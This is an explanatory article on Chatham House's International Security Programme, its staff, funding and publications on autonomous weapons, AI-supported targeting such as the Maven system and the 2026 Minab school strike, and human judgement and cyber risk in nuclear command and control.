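# Chatham House's International Security Programme on military AI and autonomous weapons

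## The programme, its researchers and the terms of the debate

Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is a policy institute and registered charity in London. Researchers in its International Security Programme study war, weapons and defence policy. Since the mid-2010s, they and outside authors have written about weapons that pick their own targets, software that proposes targets to commanders, and the roles of computers and human judgement in nuclear decisions. In each case, a machine does part of the work that leads up to the use of force, and the dispute is over how much of that work people must do themselves.

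The programme is part of the institute's Global Governance and Security Centre, alongside the teams for international law, global health and digital society, according to Chatham House's 2025 advertisement for a *Programme Director*. Chatham House's *International Security Programme* page groups the research into three pillars: "Strengthening the Global Security Architecture", "Reducing Technological Risks to Security" and "Preventing Violent Conflict". Military AI falls under technological risks. So do nuclear weapons when the concern is a hacked warning system, though arms control treaties fit better under security architecture.

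Papers from 2017 and 2018 carry the programme's older name, the International Security Department. A separate Digital Society team also works on AI. Digital Watch's *Chatham House* overview credits the institute's AI research to both teams, so a Chatham House publication on AI is not always the programme's.

### How the team publishes

The team publishes its longer work mainly as research papers, which outside reviewers read before publication. Its shorter pieces are expert comments, signed reactions to events that take a few minutes to read. Every long paper carries a notice that Chatham House holds no opinions of its own and that the authors alone are responsible for the content. "The programme's position" is therefore shorthand for what its authors have tended to argue.

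These are the main publications on military AI and nuclear decisions. All but the expert comment of March 2026 are long studies.

- 28 April 2014: Lewis, Williams and colleagues, *Too Close for Comfort*
- 26 January 2017: Cummings, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*
- January 2018: Unal and Lewis, *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*
- 14 June 2018: Cummings, Roff and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs*
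- 7 March 2022: Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*
- December 2023: Messmer and colleagues, *Reducing nuclear weapons risk*
- 27 March 2026: Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*
- 28 April 2026: Bego, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…*, on competition between countries in AI

The programme's papers draw on its meetings. In July 2017 the institute brought together specialists in nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and AI, two of whom had prepared papers for the day, and Unal and Lewis used the results in their study six months later. Some events are public, such as an on-the-record online panel in December 2021 that took questions from the audience. It had the same title as a paper that appeared three months later, *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*. Other conversations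 are closed. Under the Chatham House Rule, which the institute devised, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there.

Officials speak more freely on such terms, but readers cannot always check what they said. Confidential interviews have the same limitation. In the 2022 paper, Unal and colleagues rely partly on such interviews for a version of a 1995 false alarm in which Russian officials staged the opening of the president's "nuclear briefcase" a day late, for show.

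### Staff and outside authors

Patricia Lewis, a nuclear physicist, led the team for much of this period. She had earlier directed VERTIC, a London centre that studies how to verify arms agreements, and UNIDIR, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research in Geneva. By April 2014 she was Chatham House's research director for international security. A later XCEPT profile, *Patricia Lewis*, gives her title as research director for Conflict, Science & Transformation and director of the programme. Chatham House now lists her as a former director, and Wikipedia's *Patricia Lewis (physicist)* describes her as an independent consultant.

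Beyza Unal had worked in a strategic analysis branch at NATO. She was a research fellow when she and Lewis published on the hacking of nuclear systems in 2018, and deputy director by the time of the 2022 paper. She has since left. Of the staff described here, Yasmin Afina has done the research closest to AI-supported targeting. She was a research analyst when she co-wrote the 2022 paper, and had already worked for UNIDIR and the UN's disarmament office. She was also writing a doctorate in law at the University of Essex on how an AI system's reliability affects whether a military may lawfully use it for targeting.

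Marion Messmer now directs the programme. She works on arms control, nuclear weapons policy and relations between Russia and NATO, and was previously co-director of the disarmament organisation BASIC, from 2019 to 2022, according to Chatham House's *Marion Messmer* profile. She was a senior research fellow when she led the 2023 paper. Applications for the directorship closed on 21 September 2025, and Humphreys (2026) introduced her as the new director in *Marion Messmer*, an interview published on 16 March 2026 in the institute's magazine, *The World Today*. Joyce Hakmeh, a specialist in cyber policy, was deputy director from 2022 to 2025 and is now an associate fellow, according to Chatham House's *Joyce Hakmeh* profile. Georgia Cole, a research associate, supports work on nuclear policy, emerging technologies, arms control and conflict prevention. She is also an associate editor of the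 *Journal of Cyber Policy*, according to Chatham House's *Georgia Cole* profile.

Nilza Amaral has studied armed drones and the safety of military AI, and reporters quote her on both. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), she worried that people would rely too heavily on targeting software. But Chatham House's *Nilza Amaral* profile lists her as head of research operations for the whole Global Governance and Security Centre, so her remarks are not strictly the programme's output. Katja Bego wrote the April 2026 paper for the programme and has since moved to the institute's Europe Programme.

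M. L. Cummings, who wrote the 2017 paper, came from outside the institute. She was a professor at Duke University, where she directed the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory, and had been a US Navy officer and pilot from 1988 to 1999. The paper's title page names the International Security Department and the institute's US and the Americas Programme. Both teams also put their names to the June 2018 report, but only one of its five authors, Hannah Bryce, a former assistant head, came from the security team. The others were Cummings, the Oxford researcher Heather Roff, Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist* and Jacob Parakilas of the Americas team. The two long studies that established the programme's reputation on military AI were therefore mostly the work of people it did not employ, whereas its own staff led all the nuclear papers.

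### Who pays

The 2025 advertisement requires the director to raise funds, control costs, answer for "the profitability of the work after overheads" and "ensure the work is in profit". For a charity, this means that grants and other income must cover the researchers' time and a share of the building. The director also answers to project funders, alongside senior colleagues, for the quality of research and events. Chatham House asks for "unrestricted funding where possible", meaning money that no donor has tied to a particular project.

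The papers name their backers, which makes it possible to see who paid for what:

- For the 2014 report, Lewis and colleagues thank the governments of Switzerland and Austria for supporting the project, and those of Ireland, Mexico and Norway for continuing support of the institute's nuclear work. None of the five has nuclear weapons.
- The 2018 cybersecurity paper had the Stanley Foundation, an American foundation, as its partner.
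- The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, and the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs funded the 2022 paper. In MacArthur Foundation's *Showing the uncertain factors in nuclear decisions* the foundation promotes it as a grantee's work.
- MacArthur also funded the 2023 paper, which the programme wrote with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to public policy.
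- For the June 2018 report on AI, Cummings and colleagues credit the institute's own Director's Research and Innovation Fund.
- The AI Collaborative at the Howard Baker Forum supported Bego's 2026 paper.

Cummings names no funder for the 2017 paper itself, but she thanks the sponsors of the research behind it, including the US Army, the US Air Force and the Office of Naval Research. In the 2018 report, Roff likewise thanks Google DeepMind, the government of Canada and the Future of Life Foundation. Militaries and AI companies have an obvious interest in the outcome of the debate over autonomous weapons, so their funding is worth knowing about, but it is not evidence that the money changed any conclusion.

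When a team has to cover its costs project by project, funding probably matters most before anyone starts writing, because it determines whether a question becomes a long study, a short comment or nothing. The list of papers is at least consistent with this. Outside funders repeatedly backed work on nuclear risk. On military AI, there was one study by a guest author, one that the institute paid for from its own fund and, eight years later, one with an outside sponsor. In that last paper, Bego addresses her recommendations to companies and expressly leaves aside the ethics of military AI, its usefulness in battle and how to govern it.

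Still, the list would look much the same if money had played no part, because Lewis and Messmer both came from arms control and people write about what they know. Peer review cannot show whether money influenced the list. Unal and colleagues had four anonymous reviewers and Messmer and colleagues had three, but reviewers assess the papers they are given and have no say over which papers are commissioned.

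### The terms

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. UN diplomats use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. *Code and Conflict*, from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, gives a nearly identical definition. An autonomous weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, gives the example of the Mark 24 "Fido", an American torpedo from 1943 whose microphones let it home in on German U-boats.

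Cummings defines autonomy differently. An automated system follows fixed if–then rules, so the same input always produces the same output unless something breaks. An autonomous system uses probabilities to make a best guess from its sensor data, and it may respond differently to the same input a second time. By that test the old torpedo is automated. The difference would matter to anyone drafting a ban, because a rule that followed the UN approach would depend on what a weapon does without a person, while a rule that followed hers would depend on how its computer produces decisions. She also asks whether the "weapon" is the missile or the drone that carries it.

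In AI-supported targeting, software sifts intelligence and proposes or ranks targets, but the decision to strike formally remains with a person. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to identify and strike targets and to speed proposed strikes through the chain of command. NATO bought a version from Palantir in 2025. US forces reportedly used Maven for targeting information in the 2026 war with Iran, though Chatham House noted in its comment that March that the extent of its use was unclear.

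Maven is formally distinct from an autonomous weapon because a person approves the strike. Whether that approval makes a difference in practice depends on how much time and information the person has. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, reported a panel discussion of operators who have only seconds to approve a target. All the panellists agreed that this falls short of meaningful control.

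Human control is the requirement that people can understand, direct and stop a use of force. States dispute both its wording and its purpose. One view ties it to international humanitarian law, the laws of war, under which forces must distinguish civilians from fighters, keep harm to civilians proportionate and take precautions before they attack. Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that a background paper for the UN talks treated human control only in this way, leaving out human rights law and ethical and security concerns. Under the narrower view, a weapon that reliably complied with the laws of war might need little supervision, but on broader grounds a machine that selects which person to kill could be unacceptable even if it never made a mistake.

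States debate autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. UN discussions of them began in 2013. A Group of Governmental Experts from the treaty's member states now drafts possible rules. It works by consensus, so a single government can hold up a text. The group held two formal sessions in 2025, in March and September, according to RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, sent observers to both.

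Nuclear command and control covers the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. In Russia's system in the 1990s, satellites watched the American missile fields, and radar stations such as Olenegorsk in the Arctic tracked anything that rose into the sky. Operators interpreted the signals and passed warnings up to their commanders. The president could authorise a launch through the Cheget, a portable briefcase. Only the briefcase was used to give the order to fire, but a fault or new software anywhere earlier in the chain could alter what the president believed when he opened it.

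## The case about autonomous weapons and AI-supported targeting

### The 2014 conference

Chatham House held its first conference on autonomous military technologies in London on 24 and 25 February 2014, less than three months before CCW states first met on the subject. About 150 people came from governments, armed forces, industry, universities, campaign groups and the press, according to *Chatham House conference* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Patricia Lewis introduced the first panel. The coalition's three main spokespeople all spoke: the roboticist Noel Sharkey, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, and Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. Charles Blanchard, the US Air Force's top lawyer until 2013, spoke against a ban. Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 American policy on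 autonomy in weapons, also spoke against one, but more cautiously. BAE Systems, which made an experimental autonomous aircraft called Taranis, sponsored the event.

Under the Chatham House Rule nobody could report who said what, so the public record is mostly what a few participants wrote afterwards. Scharre (2014), in *Reflections on the Chatham House Autonomy Conference*, described more agreement than he had expected. Most participants accepted automatic defences such as the ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot, which fire at incoming missiles and aircraft when a mass attack comes too fast for people to react. Most also thought an autonomous weapon could be lawful in narrow conditions, such as attacking tanks in open country with no civilians nearby, disabling a vehicle with a charge too small to hurt a bystander, or hunting mobile nuclear launchers when millions of lives were at stake.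 Participants doubted that a machine could judge proportionality when civilians were nearby. As far as Scharre could tell, everyone wanted people to keep control of lethal decisions, though they disagreed about what that meant in practice.

Stop Killer Robots objected that he had overstated the agreement among participants. It said that he could summarise the speakers' views but not the audience's, and that lawyers sympathetic to autonomous weapons had dominated the legal panel. The campaign rejected his list of lawful uses, arguing that armies do not limit a weapon to the carefully chosen case that first justified it. It also recalled several speakers who thought that weapons without meaningful human control could be both legal and useful, which weakens the claim of "universal agreement".

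Scharre and the campaign also disagreed about accountability. Scharre thought a gap in responsibility would arise only if a machine did something its user had not expected, so a completely predictable system would not have one. The campaign replied that autonomy is what makes a system hard to predict. Cummings's later definition supports the campaign, since she calls a machine that always gives the same output automated, not autonomous, so Scharre's remedy works best for simpler systems, which hardly anyone was worried about.

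Blanchard (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons at Chatham House*, thought the real disagreement was whether states should ban autonomous weapons even if they one day followed the laws of war better than soldiers do. He would not accept the extra civilian deaths that a ban would cause in that case. His opponents thought that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, whatever the death toll. One reader replied that the campaign for a ban had no intention of accepting more deaths, because cheap robotic forces would make wars more frequent and harder to control. The reply matters because it makes part of the dispute factual, and Blanchard himself conceded that strategic stability had received little attention at the conference.

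### Cummings's ladder

Cummings's 2017 paper addressed the engineering side of whether machines could ever reach that standard. A computer that acts in the world has to build a model of its surroundings from sensor data, keep the model up to date and then choose an action. This is fairly easy for a drone flying between two points, because it has maps, satellite positioning and radar, and there is little in the sky to hit. It is harder for a driverless car, which has to track every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian nearby and predict where each will be in a few seconds.

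Cummings sorts tasks by the kind of reasoning they require, extending a scheme that Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. Skill-based tasks, such as holding an aircraft level, rely on trained reactions to a stimulus. Rule-based tasks follow a procedure, as when a pilot works through the checklist for an engine fire. Knowledge-based reasoning is needed when the procedures no longer fit the situation. Her example is the captain who lost both engines over New York in 2009 and had moments to work out whether he could reach a runway or should land on the Hudson River. Experts add judgement and intuition, and choose well without comparing every option.

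Uncertainty rises at each step of this ladder because the computer has less to rely on. In a skill-based task, it can measure its error and correct it. Rules work only in situations somebody foresaw, and beyond those it is unclear which rule applies or even which facts matter. Cummings thought machine learning did not solve this, because a program could consider only the variables its designers had identified and might fail in a scene slightly different from its training data.

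Two military tasks, stopping a missile and checking a suspected target, show how the demands change:

1. Steering an interceptor into an incoming missile is a skill. Radar measures the distance between the two, the computer corrects the course, and this repeats until they meet.
2. Deciding whether to launch the interceptor is mostly a matter of rules. If an object approaches the ship above a certain speed, on a certain path and without a friendly signal, the system fires. Over open sea, few harmless things fit that description.
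3. Working out what a building beside a naval base is for takes knowledge. The file lists it as military, but newer satellite pictures show an extra wall and a separate entrance. No rule can settle what the wall means, because it might enclose an armoury or a playground. An analyst has to imagine who uses the building and then look for evidence.
4. Deciding whether to strike it this morning takes expertise. The pictures may be out of date and new ones would take time. Somebody has to judge whether the building is still a school, who would be inside at that hour, and whether any military gain could justify the harm.

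Cummings would give machines the first task and often the second, provided that the sensors are good enough, and leave the others to people. She accepted that an autonomous drone could probably hit a fixed target on a military base, as many countries' missiles already do. But in 2017 she thought a drone could not recognise a particular person and determine that its weapon would kill nobody else, and she expected that to remain true for several years.

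She was doubtful about a ban but did not dismiss it. She wrote that any prohibition "must be carefully scoped", because the software that guides a missile will closely resemble the software that steers a delivery drone. This objection is weaker than it looks, since the campaigners had already told the 2014 conference that they would leave civilian and dual-use technology alone, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of chemicals as weapons without closing the chemical industry. Scharre's objection, that a government could cheat without much risk of discovery, is harder to answer. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on its code, which inspectors cannot see from outside and states are unlikely to hand over.

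Cummings worried more urgently about who would build these systems. Aerospace and defence companies spent only about 15 per cent as much on research and development as the information and communication sector, and a third as much as carmakers. Engineers moved to better-funded employers, and in 2015 Uber hired 40 roboticists from a single centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Cummings feared that arms companies would field autonomous weapons without enough skilled people to test them, and wondered whether armies would have to lease AI from Google, Amazon or Facebook.

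### How the paper has aged

Cummings's leasing forecast has held up best. Cummings named the wrong companies but correctly predicted that the military would depend on private ones. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that US forces in the 2026 war with Iran chose targets with Palantir's Maven system, which had Anthropic's Claude model built in.

Cummings's technical evidence is now mostly of historical interest. She cited a program that identified objects correctly 15.8 per cent of the time when choosing among 22,000 categories, a result that can't be used to judge current systems. When she and colleagues reprinted the text in June 2018, they added the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, whom a self-driving car had failed to detect. Self-driving cars have since produced far more public data than any weapon has, and Cummings, now at George Mason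 University, returned to the subject in February 2026.

In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems*, Cummings (2026) sorted self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 by cause. In half of them, another driver rear-ended the self-driving car, typically because it had braked for an obstacle that may not have been there. Another third followed unexpected actions by other people. Missed objects accounted for 10 per cent and bad planning for 7 per cent. Designers had anticipated only these two smaller categories, and the others emerged on real streets. In the worst case she describes, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The Cruise car hit her, lost track of her once she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over.

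These figures show how the cars crash, but not how often. A car that seldom hits anything can still be hit from behind, so a good safety record can include a large share of rear-end crashes. Waymo's record is very good, and the company reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Cummings dismisses claims that AI drives better than people because remote staff still help the cars. That is a reasonable point about how autonomous the cars are, but they are still safer for passengers and pedestrians.

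In November 2026, however, California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no one was hurt. These failures belong on the third step of Cummings's ladder, where the usual rules of the road no longer apply and the driver has to work out what is going on. So the ladder still predicts where machines go wrong, even though it was a poor guide to how safe they could be on average. Unusual cases matter more for weapons than for cars, because an enemy will create them on purpose. Older military evidence fits this pattern. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as poor weather.

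Cummings still prefers testing to a ban. She argues that weapons move too fast for a person to supervise each decision, so people should exercise control earlier, by certifying the system before anyone uses it. She wants governments to pay for physical test ranges, because simulations would probably have missed the failures that appeared when the cars drove in traffic. Such testing suits a weapon that acts alone, but it would not necessarily catch a mistake in the information people feed into a targeting system.

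### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iran said at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren. Chatham House published its expert comment four weeks later. By then, the Trump administration had first blamed Iran, without evidence, and then opened an investigation. The *Washington Post* had reported that the school was on an American target list. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, had confirmed that his forces used AI tools to sift data and said that people would always decide what to shoot. Nobody had confirmed whether AI played any part in this strike, and the comment contained no claim that it had.

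It mainly argued that the rules for how people use targeting systems were lagging behind what the systems could do. It also warned of faulty training data, of language models that are usually but not always right, and of tools that generate targets with little human oversight.

Most of what has emerged since supports the argument about procedure. Early on, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that satellite pictures had shown the new walls and entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reported that officials in the inquiry also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. The Decoder, citing a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but that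 the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets, partly because their computer systems did not exchange information.

In October, Bloomberg reported that AI had played a larger role in the strike. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. They said Maven then recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. The software had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. The military's specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

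The two accounts are compatible. An old record caused the error, and fast software put it into a target list that people did not check properly. If so, the mistake did not come from either of the technical risks in Chatham House's comment, which were bad training data and fabricated output from a language model. The case also exposes a weakness in Cummings's ladder, because she compares computers with people who reason well, like the captain over the Hudson. An officer with a few minutes to decide on a long list of targets may only apply a rule of thumb, that a site on the list is a valid target, instead of exercising judgement.

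Much of this still rests on anonymous sources, and by late October 2026 the Pentagon had not published its findings. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime there (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The expanded use of AI might well help, since comparing new pictures with old ones is tedious work that suits a computer, but someone still has to act on the result.

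### Guardrails for Britain

In October 2026, Georgia Cole of the programme addressed the argument to the British government in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, an article written with Isabella Wilkinson for the American defence site *War on the Rocks* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). It is not a Chatham House publication, so it shows only what a member of the team thinks. The article describes Britain as investing quickly. In August, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military systems on battlefield data. In September, it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Its defence plan assigns more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030.

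They fear that all this could make Britain less safe. It depends on American technology, and some in Westminster worry about a "kill switch" that would let Washington turn the systems off. They also point to civilian deaths elsewhere. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case in that war of civilian deaths from a weapon with no human involvement. Cummings had asked when machines would be able to make such decisions reliably, and Russia apparently used the drone before that question was settled.

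Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing, openness about how the forces use AI, and a British effort to shape international rules. Requiring tests goes further than the March comment, which appealed to armed forces' self-interest. After Minab, openness looks like the more valuable of the two domestic demands. Maven could have passed a technical test and still recommended the school, because the record it used was wrong. Outsiders would have needed to know how old the records were, how long officers had to check them and whether anyone was responsible for civilian harm.

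### Rules without a treaty

Contributors to the programme therefore want rules but have little faith in a treaty. Chatham House's March comment did not oppose a treaty but considered a binding framework unlikely in the short term. It urged militaries to write their own rules in the meantime, because excessive trust in AI leads them to hit the wrong targets. It also welcomed UN discussions as a way to build confidence and share good practice. Cummings, an outside author, is more sceptical and opposes an outright ban.

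The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wants states to go much further. Since 2021 it has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, with binding limits on the rest. Its best argument is that commanders must judge the legality of each attack, which they cannot do without knowing what the weapon will hit, and when and where. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also want binding prohibitions and limits. Stop Killer Robots argues that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon even among states that never sign. It points out that by 2014 several major powers outside the landmine treaty had not used landmines for years.

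Russia and the United States have resisted binding rules. The strongest argument for their position combines two points from the 2014 conference: the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and a treaty that nobody can verify would restrain honest states while others cheated. This argument is serious, but it also applies to voluntary rules, which are no easier to verify. Scharre thought voluntary norms would at least leave every state on an equal footing.

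Minab provides evidence for both camps. If Bloomberg's account is right, the Pentagon cut back the specialists whose job was to prevent this kind of error. A military can drop its own rules whenever they become inconvenient, which is the best argument for making them binding. But attacking a school was already illegal, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered Maven, because a person formally approves each strike. For AI-supported targeting, the comment's advice would therefore be needed even if the campaigners got their treaty.

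The CCW's 128 member states did not commit to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted to negotiate it within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that Russia objected and that, after an all-night session ending on 21 November, the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations.

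Ziegler (2026) stressed in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* the failure to agree on negotiating binding rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028.

The decision supports the forecast in the March comment. The CCW is now unlikely to produce anything binding before 2028, if then. The consensus rule made this fairly easy to predict, and it does not show that the campaigners are wrong about what states ought to do. The forecast could also still prove wrong. There are enough states in favour of a treaty to negotiate one outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. Russia and the United States would probably stay out, so the main restraint on the armed forces furthest ahead with these weapons would still be the rules they write for themselves.

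## Nuclear weapons: cyber risk, AI and human judgement

### Thirteen close calls

The programme's nuclear argument began with a study of past cases, *Too Close for Comfort*, published on 28 April 2014. Patricia Lewis wrote it with Heather Williams and Sasan Aghlani, also of Chatham House, and Benoît Pelopidas of the University of Bristol. They judged that states had come close to using nuclear weapons on 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002.

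They looked for cases in which somebody contemplated using nuclear weapons and misjudgement or misperception nearly led to their use. This ruled out accidents with warheads and the Berlin crisis of 1961, in which they thought both sides had escalated as a deliberate hedge. They did not apply the rule strictly, because they included a case from 1973 that involved no misperception. Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration, and she refused. The count was one lower two years later in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016).

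The report's main finding is that inadvertent nuclear use is more likely than most people had assumed, and that individuals, often by breaking the rules, have prevented it. In November 1962 Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, received the telephone signal that Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet informer, was supposed to use to warn of an attack. Cowell guessed that the KGB had caught Penkovsky and extracted the code, so he told neither London nor Washington. Lewis and colleagues call this "prudent judgment". Unlike trained judgement, which would have followed the protocol, or gut feeling, it involves recognising how much one does not know.

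The cases cannot show how reliable such judgement is, because every one of them ended without a nuclear explosion. People also caused some of the danger, and machines sometimes ended it. In June 1980 an American general told Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then corrected the figure to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from informing President Carter when he learned in a third call that no other warning system had detected anything. A faulty computer chip had caused the alarm, and a second set of sensors showed that it was false.

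### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

The best-known case is a Soviet false alarm on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, covering for a sick colleague, was in charge of the Oko warning satellites' control centre, south-west of Moscow. Chatham House's 2022 paper gives the fullest account, relying mainly on Petrov's later interviews because nobody kept a log that night. At each step, an automated system would have needed information that was not in the satellite data.

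1. The satellites registered one missile launched from the United States, then four more, and the console rated the warning as highly reliable. The rating itself made Petrov suspicious, because it was higher than the system should have been able to give in those conditions. A machine would have had to know how its own sensors fail, and that reflected sunlight, the eventual explanation, could look like a launch.
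2. Petrov checked the other satellites, which agreed. A machine would have had to know whether they agreed for the same wrong reason. Satellites of one design can share one flaw, in which case several matching readings are worth little more than one.
3. He looked for other evidence. Bad weather prevented a visual check, and he had no confirmation from radar. A machine would have had to know that ground radar sees a missile only once it rises above the horizon, so an empty screen was not yet reassuring.
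4. He thought five missiles from a single base made no sense as a first strike. A programmer could have included that rule. But a small attack on the Soviet leadership was conceivable, and an enemy who learned of the rule could have exploited it.
5. He had to report something within minutes, and later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He reported a false alarm. A machine would have needed instructions about how to weigh a needless nuclear war against a missed attack, and a person would have had to write them.

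A computer could do much of this better than a frightened officer. Suppose the satellites always detect a real attack but give a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and the chance of an American attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a real attack is about 1 per cent. If the nightly chance of an attack is instead 1 in 1,000, that probability rises to about 50 per cent, the same as Petrov's estimate. Satellites cannot measure the nightly chance of an attack, because it depends on what American leaders intend.

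In 1983 Moscow was bad at estimating how likely a nuclear attack was. Under Operation RYaN, Soviet spies watched for signs of a coming strike, such as British blood banks buying more blood. Their reports were often inflated, and alarming reports led their superiors to ask for more. Software that based its initial estimate of the likelihood of attack on this intelligence would probably have been more likely than Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, to treat that year's false missile alarm as real.

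Petrov may also have mattered less than his legend suggests. The satellite warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically before he judged them. Soviet policy was probably to wait for stronger evidence than a satellite alarm before firing, and senior officers knew that the satellites were unreliable. The episode is still good evidence that a machine can report a false alarm with high confidence, but it is weaker evidence that one man prevented a war.

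### When the warning is a forgery

In January 2018 the programme moved from studying machine faults to studying sabotage. In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Unal and Lewis (2018) identified 13 areas that an attacker might exploit, from the links between command centres to the weather data used in targeting.

Some attacks would begin in the supply chain, years before a crisis. A manufacturer, or someone who had infiltrated one, could alter a chip so that it leaked or corrupted information, or stopped working. Debris from North Korea's Unha-3 rocket contained parts from Britain, the United States and South Korea, which shows how many outsiders may handle a weapon's components. Malicious software could lie dormant until a launch order arrived. Other attacks would target information in transit. Data manipulation changes a genuine message, jamming blocks it, and spoofing creates a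 false one that appears to come from a trusted source.

False data is usually more dangerous than an obvious system failure. When a channel goes dead, the crew know they lack information and can try another, but a successful forgery gives them no reason to check. American procedure requires confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, before a nuclear response. If one fails, the warning remains unconfirmed, but an attacker who feeds the same false data to both can make a false warning appear confirmed. The exception is a severe crisis, when the sudden loss of warning satellites could itself look like the start of an attack.

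Unal and Lewis thought that attempts to hack nuclear systems were relatively likely and becoming more so. Two months later, in the magazine article *Cyber Armageddon*, Unal (2018) wrote that a successful attack would take "extraordinary state-level capabilities" and access to closed networks.

The paper acknowledges that the public evidence was thin. Its account of command and control draws mainly on American sources because other nuclear states published so little. It reports that a 1997 exercise exposed weaknesses in American military telecommunications and that auditors found security gaps at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 2008. This evidence does not show whether American systems were more vulnerable than others or merely better documented. Some believed that Perimeter, a Soviet back-up command system, could retaliate automatically, but a retired Russian colonel maintained that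 a crew always had to carry out the launch. The paper asks how much automation Russia still has but cannot answer the question.

This paper deals with hacking, and about three paragraphs of it cover AI. Their one important idea is automation bias, the tendency to believe a computer's output without questioning it. An attacker who deceives the software may also deceive everyone who trusts it. The rest of the passage is less careful. Citing a futurist's blog, it says Russia has an autonomous submarine that can launch ballistic missiles. The weapon, which the Pentagon called Kanyon, is actually a giant nuclear-powered torpedo that carries its own warhead.

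The remedies involve engineering and procedure more than AI: secure design from the start, analogue back-ups for digital links, hotlines for cyber incidents and more time to decide. For example, an American submarine that receives a launch order at an unexpected time must, as a precaution, surface and validate it.

### Instinct and its limits

The next long study appeared on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. In *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, Beyza Unal, Julia Cournoyer, Calum Inverarity and Yasmin Afina examined how people make decisions in a nuclear crisis. They argued that people under pressure rely on quick, intuitive thinking as well as slow reasoning, and that both can fail, whereas deterrence theory generally assumes that leaders are rational.

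They distinguish two kinds of error, bias and noise. Bias pushes judgements in the same direction, as when an officer who expects an attack reads every signal as proof of one. Noise is random variation, as when two equally qualified officers see the same screen and only one raises the alarm. A computer running fixed software could remove much of the noise, but any bias its designers built in would lead every command post that used it to make the same mistake.

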